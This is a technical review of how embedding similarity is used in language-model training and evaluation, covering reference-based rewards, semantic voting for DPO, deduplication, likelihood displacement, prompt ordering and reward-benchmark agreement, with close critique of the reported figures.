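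The 131.8% figure compares 38.5 with 16.6, the score of the model trained with the AI judge. That model scored well below the untrained one, so the percentage partly reflects its decline. The factor of 50 compares RLA's 59.6 with 1.2 for supervised fine-tuning on TriviaQA without web text. The untrained Llama3 scored 57.1 there, so RLA improved on it by only 2.5 points, and nearly all of the ratio comes from the fine-tuned model's low score. The fine-tuned model still scored 53.3 when the prompt included web text, so it hadn't lost its general ability to answer trivia questions.

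Supervised fine-tuning did best on MS MARCO itself, on every measure, with and without web text. The Tibetan translation results had the same pattern. Here too, the smaller losses on other tasks may come from on-policy training rather than embeddings.

RLA's best result is a gain of 10.5 points over the untrained model on TriviaQA with web text. Smaller gains are less certain, because Lins and Xu report the best of five trials on each text-generation task. They also trained a model with labels based on cross-entropy instead of cosine similarity, and it scored 24.5 on ROUGE-L with web text, about the same as the untrained model. The cosine labels therefore seem to contain useful information about the answers.

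### Labelling answers by agreement

RLA needs a reference for every question. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, did without references by treating agreement among the policy's own answers as a sign of quality. Researchers already do this for mathematics by sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer as correct. Two good translations rarely match word for word, so Jiang and colleagues used cosine similarity to count partial agreement:

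1. The policy writes 64 answers to a prompt.
2. SimCSE, a sentence encoder based on BERT, embeds them.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the answers by their embeddings. Only the largest group stays, which removes broken and off-topic answers.
4. Each remaining answer gets a voting score, which is the sum of its cosine similarities to the others divided by the size of the group.
5. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one, the answer with the lowest score becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains the policy on the pair.

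Here is the voting step, with invented similarities, for four translations of the German sentence "Der Zug fährt erst um acht" ("The train doesn't leave until eight").

| Translation | To A | To B | To C | To D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The train doesn't leave until eight" | – | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.620 |
| B: "The train only leaves at eight" | 0.92 | – | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.655 |
| C: "The train leaves at eight" | 0.84 | 0.92 | – | 0.82 | 0.645 |
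| D: "The first train leaves at eight" | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.82 | – | 0.580 |

For B, the sum is 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.78 = 2.62, and dividing by 4 gives 0.655. B becomes the chosen answer and D, which mistakes "erst" for "first", becomes the rejected one. This label is right, but voting favours answers that are similar to the others, as bland answers often are. As a result, C, which drops the point of the sentence, scores higher than A, the most natural translation.

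#### When the common answer is wrong

Now suppose the policy usually mistranslates "erst". Three of its four translations are versions of D, with similarities of 0.95 to one another and 0.72 to A. Each version of D scores (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.72)/4 = 0.655, and A scores 3 × 0.72/4 = 0.54. The only correct translation becomes the rejected answer, and DPO makes the mistake more probable. With 64 answers, the clustering step might remove the correct minority before the vote. Both answers in the pair would then contain the same mistake, so training on the pair couldn't correct it.

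Semantic voting should therefore work best when good answers resemble one another and bad ones go wrong in different ways. It should handle random slips, such as a missing clause, better than errors the policy repeats, such as an idiom it consistently gets wrong or a false claim that appears in most of its answers.

Jiang and colleagues checked how often the vote is right by comparing its ranking of the answers with that of MetricX, a Google model that predicts human ratings of translations. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 across two policies and four languages. Without ties, a tau of 0.18 means that the two rankings agree on 59% of pairs. The vote should be right more often about the most and least central of dozens of answers than about two random ones, but many labels are probably still wrong.

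#### Results

Jiang and colleagues compared semantic voting with two other ways to build preference pairs without references. In self-judging, the policy grades its own answers on a 5-point scale. In entropy minimisation, the preferred answers are those the policy generated with the most confidence. The table shows BLEU for translation into English and ROUGE-L for summaries.

| Policy and task | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
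|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, German | 16.4 | 18.3 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen-7B, news summaries | 16.4 | 7.5 | 17.7 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3B, German | 6.4 | 4.8 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3B, news summaries | 7.2 | 0.2 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama-8B, German | 20.2 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Llama-8B, medical summaries | 29.5 | 10.3 | 33.9 | 29.7 |

The main strength of semantic voting is that it rarely makes a model worse. Both alternatives sometimes ruined a model, while its worst result was a drop from 27.8 to 27.7 on medical summaries with Llama-3B. But entropy minimisation beat it on all six tasks with that model, often by a wide margin. Building the pairs took between 0.1% and 5% of the time that the other two methods needed.

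Some of the gains may come from formatting. The prompts told the models to put the final answer inside a special marker, and answers without the marker didn't count. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen-7B a higher length limit because its long reasoning was more likely to reach the limit before the answer. Before training, it scored lower on German than the smaller Qwen-3B, so missing answers may have lowered its score. Every training pair contained two complete answers, which could have taught the model to finish. Llama-8B started from a higher score and gained only 0.5 points on German.

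Any training might produce gains like these, since earlier research had found that even random rewards can improve some models. Jiang and colleagues therefore swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair and repeated the training. The swapped pairs always gave worse results than the original ones, and nearly always left the model worse than before training. This is good evidence that it matters which answer in a pair is labelled as chosen, although it doesn't show how many individual labels are correct.

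The models were tested on the same inputs they were trained on, although they never saw the reference translations. On four other translation datasets, average BLEU rose from 18.6 to 20.9 for Qwen-1.5B and from 7.3 to 8.2 for Llama-1B, although Llama-1B's French score fell.

Voting also made the policy's answers more similar. For Qwen-7B on German, the spread of the answers' embeddings fell by about a fifth, while the variety of words barely changed. Jiang and colleagues suggest raising the sampling temperature if variety matters. That makes the policy pick less probable words more often, but it can't restore a good answer that training has made very unlikely.

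The choice of encoder made little difference for Qwen-1.5B. For the weaker Llama-1B, average BLEU ranged from 3.5 to 5.1 depending on the encoder, and the lowest was slightly below the score before training. A cross-encoder did no better than SimCSE. When the researchers used the voting scores as GRPO rewards instead of using them to make DPO pairs, results fluctuated between runs. Sorting the scores into five equal bands made the results steadier, probably because it removed many of the small differences that GRPO would otherwise have enlarged.

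*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers affects the result much more than the quality of the rejected ones. This limits semantic voting, where the chosen answer is the policy's own typical answer. The method can make poor answers rarer, but it gives the policy nothing better than its typical answers to learn from.

### Keeping the pairs that resemble the policy's answers

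Krishna and Sahoo's filter keeps the preference pairs closest to the policy's own answers. They tested it on GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters.

Krishna and Sahoo measured closeness with the style encoder of Wegmann and colleagues, so the filter favored pairs that matched the policy's tone rather than its topic. In each of two rounds, they selected records based on the policy's latest answers and trained the reward model on those records before the next stage of PPO. They tried four selection rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the resulting policies with two that had ordinary reward models, one trained on 2,000 records and the other on the full 75,000. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the filtered version won.

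| Answers that must resemble the policy's | Against 2,000 records, rounds 1 and 2 | Against 75,000 records, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chosen and rejected | 54, 55 | 38, 41 |
| Chosen in half the records, rejected in the other half | 50, 53 | 36, 55 |
| Rejected | 53, 57 | 37, 55 |
| Chosen | 56, 59 | 40, 41 |

Filtering helped a little when the baseline had the same amount of data. Against a baseline trained on the full dataset, all four filtered versions lost after one round, but two were ahead after the second. Those two gained 18 or 19 points in the second round, while the other two hardly changed. The filtering rule that did best against the smaller baseline was among the worst against the full-data one. Krishna and Sahoo don't give the number of test prompts, so these patterns may be noise.

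Each round of PPO took about 1.5 hours, compared with 56 hours for the full version. Much of that reduction comes from running PPO on fewer prompts, which could be done without a filter. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that two rounds on one small model are too few to show how the method behaves over longer training, and that they collected no human judgments. They also didn't try another encoder, so we don't know whether matching the tone was better than matching the topic.

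The selection followed the policy to some extent. Depending on the rule, the second round reselected 51% to 71% of the records from the first.

### Removing near-duplicates

Developers also use similarity to remove examples that repeat one another. Duplicates waste computing time and give some subjects too much weight. If a test question has a near-copy in the training data, the test score will be too high.

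Comparing every pair of texts in a large dataset takes too long, even with a bi-encoder. In 2023, Abbas and colleagues introduced SemDeDup, which sorts the embeddings into clusters and then compares only texts in the same cluster. A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, but dividing them into 10,000 clusters of 100 would leave only about 50 million pairs to compare. However, the method misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

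The approach is still in use. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes applying it to video with 10,000 clusters, keeping the highest-resolution copy of each duplicated clip and removing about 30% of the training data. For smaller text datasets, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SemHash, a library that searches for approximate nearest neighbours instead of clustering. It can process 1.8 million records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor and check for overlap between training and test data.

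Choosing the similarity cutoff is the difficult part. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built a training set of 2 trillion tokens from web pages and used GPT-4o to check whether pairs with high similarity were duplicates. The table's middle column shows the percentage of pairs that were not duplicates, and the last column shows that percentage after a change to the method.

| Cosine similarity | Wrongly flagged as duplicates | With combined evidence |
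|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 37.5 | 28.0 |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 54.5 | 29.7 |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 85.0 | 44.4 |

Even at similarities above 0.99, more than a third of the flagged pairs were different documents. Li and colleagues explain that technical documents often have very high similarities because they share so much terminology. One of the four encoders they tested wrongly matched pages that began the same way, and its error rate was above 40% even at high similarities. They chose Google's embeddinggemma-300m.

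They changed the method to require evidence from several neighbours before removing a document. A neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.99 adds 8 points, one between 0.92 and 0.94 adds 3, and a document is removed only when its total exceeds 10. Removing a document with one near-copy therefore requires at least one more match, such as a weaker one that brings the total to 11. This lowered the error rates, but they remained high.

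After an ordinary filter for shared word sequences, this step removed another 19.4% of the documents, and models trained without it did worse on benchmarks. Many of the removed pages used a common template, such as salary calculators for different US states. Li and colleagues treat such pages as having the same meaning, although a model meant to learn each state's tax rates would need the differences. CuraWeb is for pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses raw text. Preference datasets are much smaller, so each wrongly removed example matters more.

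### Pairs that are too similar for DPO

A preference pair can also cause problems when its two answers are similar. Krishna and Sahoo's first rule tends to select such pairs. If the chosen and rejected answers both have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the policy's answer, their similarity to each other is at least 2 × 0.95² − 1 ≈ 0.81. Krishna and Sahoo used this rule to train a reward model. In DPO, where the pairs directly change the probabilities of the answers, similar pairs can have the opposite of the intended effect.

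The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability drops from −20 to −25 and the rejected answer's from −21 to −40. The gap grows from 1 to 15, as intended, but the chosen answer is now about 150 times less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to other good answers, but it can also go to bad ones, which is dangerous.

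#### How "No" over "Never" can lead to "Yes"

They found that the effect can occur even with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

The explanation comes from how a language model picks a token. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's output vector and the hidden state, a fixed-size vector for the text so far. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. In a simplified analysis, Razin and colleagues show that training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

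Suppose the output vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, 2) for "Never" and (−2, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (0, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" relative to both. "No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate, which probably carries most of their meaning, and it cancels in the subtraction, so the update depends only on how the two words differ.

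For longer answers, similarity between the hidden states matters as well. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer, giving H⁺ for the chosen answer and H⁻ for the rejected one, and define the CHES score as

H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. If H⁺ is (3, 4), an H⁻ of (4, 4) gives 28 − 25 = 3, while an H⁻ of (4, −3) gives 0 − 25 = −25. Unlike cosine similarity, the score depends on the lengths of the vectors, so a long rejected answer tends to raise it. The hidden states come from the policy, not from a separate encoder.

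To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of its ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell. Two simpler measures didn't predict the fall: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the dot product of the final hidden states. The researchers didn't test the cosine similarity from a sentence encoder, so their results give no evidence that it would find the harmful pairs.

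#### Losing refusals

The most worrying result is that safety training can make models refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues had two models each write two answers to every request in an unsafe set, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so they used a separate reward model to pick the preferred one. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

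Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. The filter could keep up to 15% of the data before refusals began to fall again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. A developer who already has refusal labels could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs.

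The other common remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. In Razin and colleagues' tests, this also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rates more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppresses the decline in the chosen answers' probability.

#### When similar pairs help

Semantic voting takes both answers from the same cluster, so its pairs are similar, yet DPO on them usually improved the policy. When Jiang and colleagues instead took the chosen answer from the largest cluster and the rejected one from the smallest, the results were significantly worse. One possible reason is that in translation, any probability the chosen answer loses can go to other good translations. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports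 that one DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, argue that the two answers in a preference pair should be close in everything except quality. If the better answer also differs in length and style, the policy may learn those differences instead. They divided the quality gap between the answers, as measured by a reward model, by a measure of their total difference. Across their training sets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone. Pairs from a single model gave the best results. Llama 2's length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.6% to 22.4% with pairs it wrote itself, but only to 13.3% with pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one.

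These findings are compatible with those of Razin and colleagues. Two refusals are close in wording and equally good, so the difference between them is mostly noise. Two answers that differ only in one corrected mistake are also close, but that difference is what the policy should learn. A similarity score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a filter based on it also needs a measure of quality. The studies are hard to compare directly because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, they measure similarity differently. Huang and Goyal used edits and log-probabilities rather than embeddings.

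Difficult pairs can still be useful for training. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs whose two answers had nearly equal ratings. Under DPO, these pairs gave worse results than pairs with a clear gap. But the same data improved the model when the researchers ran DPO on the easier pairs first, then used only the chosen answers from the difficult pairs for supervised fine-tuning. Nearly equal ratings don't always mean similar text, but this approach would also avoid displacement, because supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

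### Ordering the prompts

Similarity can also determine the order of training prompts. Training often moves from easy problems to hard ones, which requires an estimate of each problem's difficulty. *HAMMER* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead places dissimilar problems next to each other, to train the policy on a wide range of problems early and keep it from learning behavior that suits only one kind.

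The method embeds each prompt by averaging the policy's hidden states over the prompt's tokens, then looks for the order of prompts with the lowest total similarity between neighbours. For example, suppose two geometry problems, G1 and G2, have a similarity of 0.9, and two probability problems, P1 and P2, have a similarity of 0.8. Across the two topics, the similarity is 0.3 between G1 and P1 and between G2 and P2, and 0.2 for the other two pairs. The order G1, G2, P1, P2 has a total of 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.9, while the order G1, P2, G2, P1 has a total of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, the lowest possible.

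Finding the best order for thousands of prompts would take too long, so HAMMER uses an approximation. It starts from a random prompt and repeatedly moves to one of the unused prompts least similar to the current one. According to the paper's text, it does this many times and keeps the order with the lowest total similarity between consecutive prompts. The pseudocode keeps the highest total instead, so this line is worth checking when reimplementing the method.

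Yang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with GRPO and with a variant called DAPO, and compared HAMMER's ordering with a random one. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on the first attempt after GRPO training.

| Test | 1.7B, random | 1.7B, HAMMER | 4B, random | 4B, HAMMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.3 | 40.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 26.3 | 40.0 | 43.7 |
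| AMC 2023 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
| Olympiad | 53.3 | 54.0 | 62.5 | 63.7 |

HAMMER was ahead in all eight comparisons here and in all eight with DAPO. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 3% to 4%, based on scores that combine single attempts, repeated attempts and majority votes. The 16 gains they list average about 2.5 points. The consistent direction of these gains is more persuasive than the size of any one. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs with the same order.

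On AIME 2024 with the smaller model, the opposite order, with similar problems next to each other, did worse than HAMMER. Training on problems from hard to easy matched HAMMER at its best but later became unstable, and training from easy to hard improved more slowly. HAMMER needs only one pass of the prompts through the model, whereas estimating difficulty usually means having a model attempt each problem several times.

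The theory supports HAMMER less strongly than the results do. Yang and colleagues argue that a varied set of early prompts helps the policy generalise, and prove that their diversity measure is highest when the similarities between all pairs in the set are lowest. But HAMMER minimises only the similarities between consecutive prompts. An order that alternates between geometry and probability has low similarity at every step, even if the first hundred prompts contain no algebra. In their data, the early part of the HAMMER order was more varied than a random selection of the same size, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Picking each new prompt for its distance from all the earlier ones would be more direct, but Yang and colleagues don't compare this approach with HAMMER.

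## How well similarity measures the quality of an answer

Rewards and labels based on a reference rest on the assumption that an answer close to a good answer is also good. This assumption can fail even if the encoder measures similarity in meaning perfectly. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the reference is "Boil the egg for six minutes." One model writes "Boil the egg for about six minutes." Another writes "Six minutes for a medium egg, seven for a large one. Then put it in cold water, or the yolk will keep cooking." The second answer is more useful than the reference, but its similarity to the reference should be lower than the first answer's because it adds information.

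Cosine similarity is highest when the answer matches the reference, so no answer can score above the reference. The score is most useful when the reference is better than nearly all the answers, because answers less similar to it are then usually worse. If the answers are as good as the reference, a low score may mean only that an answer is different.

Students' answers can also be similar but differ in quality. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) found that solutions with nearby embeddings received somewhat more similar human marks on average, but the relationship was weak. A physics mark can depend on a sign or a unit, a tiny part of the text.

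### Agreement with people's choices

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how often reference-based scores pick the answer that people prefer. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. They removed ties, very short or long texts, and prompts that some models refused to answer, which left 889 pairs of answers. Nine language models wrote reference answers to each prompt.

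Their main score was BLEU. It calculates what share of the answer's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference, and combines the four shares into one number. If the answer has c words and the reference has a larger number r, BLEU multiplies the result by

e^(1 − r/c)

so an answer of 80 words keeps 78% of its score against a reference of 100 words. With several references, a sequence can match any of them.

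| Way of choosing the better answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Pick the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

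The paper reports 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in its results section. The 77.6% figure is safer because the results section reports the two reward models side by side. Using that figure, BLEU with five references trails the larger reward model by 3.4 points rather than 1.4. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points.

In Chang and colleagues' study, BERTScore agreed with people about as often as BLEU when both used a single reference from Claude. This is their closest evidence about embeddings, because they did not test the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score agreed with people more often than either did alone, so the two probably make different mistakes.

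#### How much the reference matters

With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer. But the strongest model didn't necessarily write the best references. Gemini's were 4.5 times as long as the answers on average, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78).

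BLEU's length penalty may explain part of this. When the reference is 4.5 times as long as the answer, making the answer 10% longer multiplies the penalty factor by about 1.5. When the reference is 1.6 times as long, the same change multiplies the factor by only 1.16. BLEU therefore behaves more like a rule that prefers the longer answer when it uses Gemini's references. Chang and colleagues also suggest that long references contain many phrases that neither answer matches, and that these obscure the useful matches. Cosine similarity has no explicit length penalty, so long references might affect it differently.

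The test also favors reference-based scores. The chatbots' answers date from 2023, while many of the references came from much stronger models released later, so an answer closer to the reference is usually better. The result is weaker evidence that these scores can compare two answers that are both as good as the reference.

Agreement also varied by subject. On a larger set of about 18,000 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did badly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can take many forms.

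### Training with BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a GRPO reward. They started with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came from an existing training set in which people had written nearly half the answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models on four sets of test instructions, and the table gives the average scores.

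| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, same number of updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The Llama model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the 50,000 prompts. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains from BLEU don't come from GRPO alone. BLEU performed close to the reward model on two of the three trained models, but on Qwen2.5-3B it produced only about 60% of the reward model's gain.

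Supervised fine-tuning on the same references did better than training with BLEU as the reward on both Qwen models when the number of updates was equal. As in the Tibetan translation experiments, much of the benefit may come from having good references, whether the policy imitates them or is rewarded for resembling them.

The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B also made more factual claims that a web search supported. On LongFact, a test of long factual answers, it scored 89.0, compared with 87.0 for the model trained with the reward model and 81.6 for the model trained with one pass of supervised fine-tuning. BLEU rewards an answer for including the particular names and numbers in the reference.

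Two of the paper's authors also compared answers to 120 prompts without knowing which model had written them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other model's in 67.5% of cases, and the second did so in 52.5%. The second annotator therefore preferred the other model's answer in 47.5% of cases, and preferred the BLEU-trained model's more often only if fewer than 5% of the judgments were ties. The evidence supports rough parity between the two models at best.

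### PrefBERT learns from ratings

PrefBERT, the cross-encoder that Li and colleagues trained to score answers against a reference, has 150 million parameters and doesn't read the question. Its training set contains 19,000 examples, each with a quality rating s from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues rescaled the rating to a target r between 0 and 1 and trained the network to predict it:

r = (s − 1)/4

r̂ = σ(w · h + b)

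L = average of (r̂ − r)²

Here h is the network's pooled vector for the pair of texts, and w and b are the weights of a final layer. A rating of 4 becomes a target of 0.75, so a prediction of 0.55 gives a squared error of 0.04.

This loss trains PrefBERT to predict how people or other raters would judge an answer's quality, given the reference, whereas contrastive training teaches an encoder which texts belong together. PrefBERT can learn that an extra example is harmless and a missing condition is serious, even if both change the text by the same amount.

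Li and colleagues compared rewards in GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, starting from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. GPT-4 rated the test answers from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
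| GRPO with a 3B reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

In GPT-4's evaluation, PrefBERT was as good a reward as a model 20 times its size, while BERTScore made both policies worse. People also preferred the policy trained with PrefBERT to the other 3B policies, although it led the one trained with ROUGE-L by only 0.05 points.

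Some of the average human ratings can't be right, because PrefBERT's reported overall average of 3.36 is lower than its ratings on all three test sets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If the ratings for each test set are correct, the overall averages should be about 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the untrained model, 3.20 for ROUGE-L and 3.18 for BERTScore. PrefBERT would still rank first, but BERTScore would drop from slightly above the untrained model to slightly below it.

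Formatting may also have contributed to PrefBERT's lead. About 81% of answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT used headings, lists or similar markup, compared with 24% from the policy trained with BERTScore, and the annotators often found such answers easier to read.

#### Why BERTScore worked in one study and failed in another

Chang and colleagues also tried BERTScore as a reward, and their results were very different from those of Li and colleagues. With five references and the 1,000 hardest prompts, BERTScore raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 34.3 to 44.2, the same average BLEU reached with five references.

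The starting models probably account for much of the difference. Chang and colleagues trained base models, which often failed to follow the instruction at all, so resembling any decent answer was an improvement. Li and colleagues started from models that already wrote reasonable answers, which could get worse by becoming more like a poor reference answer.

Their references were also less reliable. One of the three datasets, ELI5, consists of questions and answers from Reddit, and Li and colleagues attribute some of the poor results of supervised fine-tuning to its casual and sometimes incorrect answers. On ELI5, GPT-4's rating of the 1.5B model fell from 3.61 to 2.34 with BERTScore and to 2.18 with supervised fine-tuning. Both methods trained the model to write answers more like the ones from Reddit. But the 3B model's rating on ELI5 fell only about 0.1 points with BERTScore, so bad references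 can't be the whole explanation.

Neither study compared a cross-encoder with the cosine similarity of whole-text embeddings. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* made a related comparison for Thai, replacing its cross-encoder reward with the similarity from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder. Outputs became much shorter and the policy was less prone to gaining reward through length, but the new reward gave weaker guidance about meaning. It compared outputs with a source text rather than a reference answer.

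### Why agreement doesn't guarantee a useful reward

A score that often agrees with people on existing pairs of answers can still work poorly as a training reward. In Chang and colleagues' results, BLEU with Gemini's references agreed with people 69.5% of the time, but training on it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average only from 34.3 to 34.6. They also found that combining BLEU with the reward model improved agreement, but a model trained on the combination scored 43.9, slightly below BLEU alone (45.3) and the reward model alone (44.1).

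Across five reference models, the correlation between agreement and training results was 0.34. The paper describes this as moderately strong, but with only five models it could easily be chance. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training, so the length penalty may have led the policy to fill the available space rather than improve the content.

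#### The policy writes different answers

Agreement studies usually use answers from several chatbots. During training, the reward has to rank answers from a single policy, and the differences between them may be smaller. A similarity score that can distinguish a fluent answer from a broken one may be of little use for ranking answers that are all fluent and on topic.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately reward models compare pairs of existing answers and pairs written by the policy. They used a strong reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained several weaker ones on its labels. A reward model trained only on existing answers was right on 76.2% of the existing pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs. One trained on the policy's answers was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. The first model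 would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, although the second is better at the comparisons needed in training.

#### The size of the differences

Agreement also depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while most reinforcement learning algorithms use the size of the difference. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 rank them perfectly but give an ordinary policy-gradient update almost no signal.

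Razin and colleagues proved a limit on how fast training can go in this situation. If V is the average variance of the rewards for the starting policy's answers to a prompt, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

when other conditions are equal. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The limit applies to the true quality as well as to the reward.

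They tested the idea by squeezing the true preference scores together without changing their order. The resulting reward was 100% accurate but raised true quality more slowly than several inaccurate reward models. After one pass over the data, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on existing pairs. The negative correlation is partly because they deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance, so it isn't evidence that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gains best, with a correlation of 0.94.

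These runs used RLOO, which compares each answer with the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Li and colleagues suggest that BERTScore failed because its scores changed so little during training. Because GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, unreliable differences between answers are a more likely cause of failure there than small ones.

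#### What reward benchmarks can predict

Researchers have found the same problem with learned reward models. In synthetic experiments, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test in which a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Scores on this test predicted well how effectively a reward model picked the best of several finished answers. They predicted PPO results less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model could still train a policy badly if the policy came from a different model family.

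Choosing among finished answers only requires ranking them correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this, however close together its scores are. An agreement study is therefore better evidence for using similarity to choose among answers than for using it as a reward.

RewardBench 2 also shows that the reward models in the BLEU comparison were far from perfect. The 27B model scored 75.3 overall but only 37.5 on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", where guessing would score 25. The fact that BLEU came close to this model on Chatbot Arena therefore doesn't show that BLEU is a dependable measure of quality.

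### Similarity as a reported score

Researchers also use similarity to compare finished models. In *SemScore*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) proposed scoring a model's answer by its cosine similarity to a human-written one, as an alternative to counting shared words. They used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. When asked what people say after someone arrives safely, one model wrote "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues." The reference was "Glad you made it safe and sound." A human gave the answer the top rating, but its ROUGE-L score, which depends on shared words, was only 0.143.

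Aynetdinov and Akbik ranked 12 models by their average scores on 252 instructions and compared the rankings with human ratings. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings, and Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line.

| Measure | Kendall's tau | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 |
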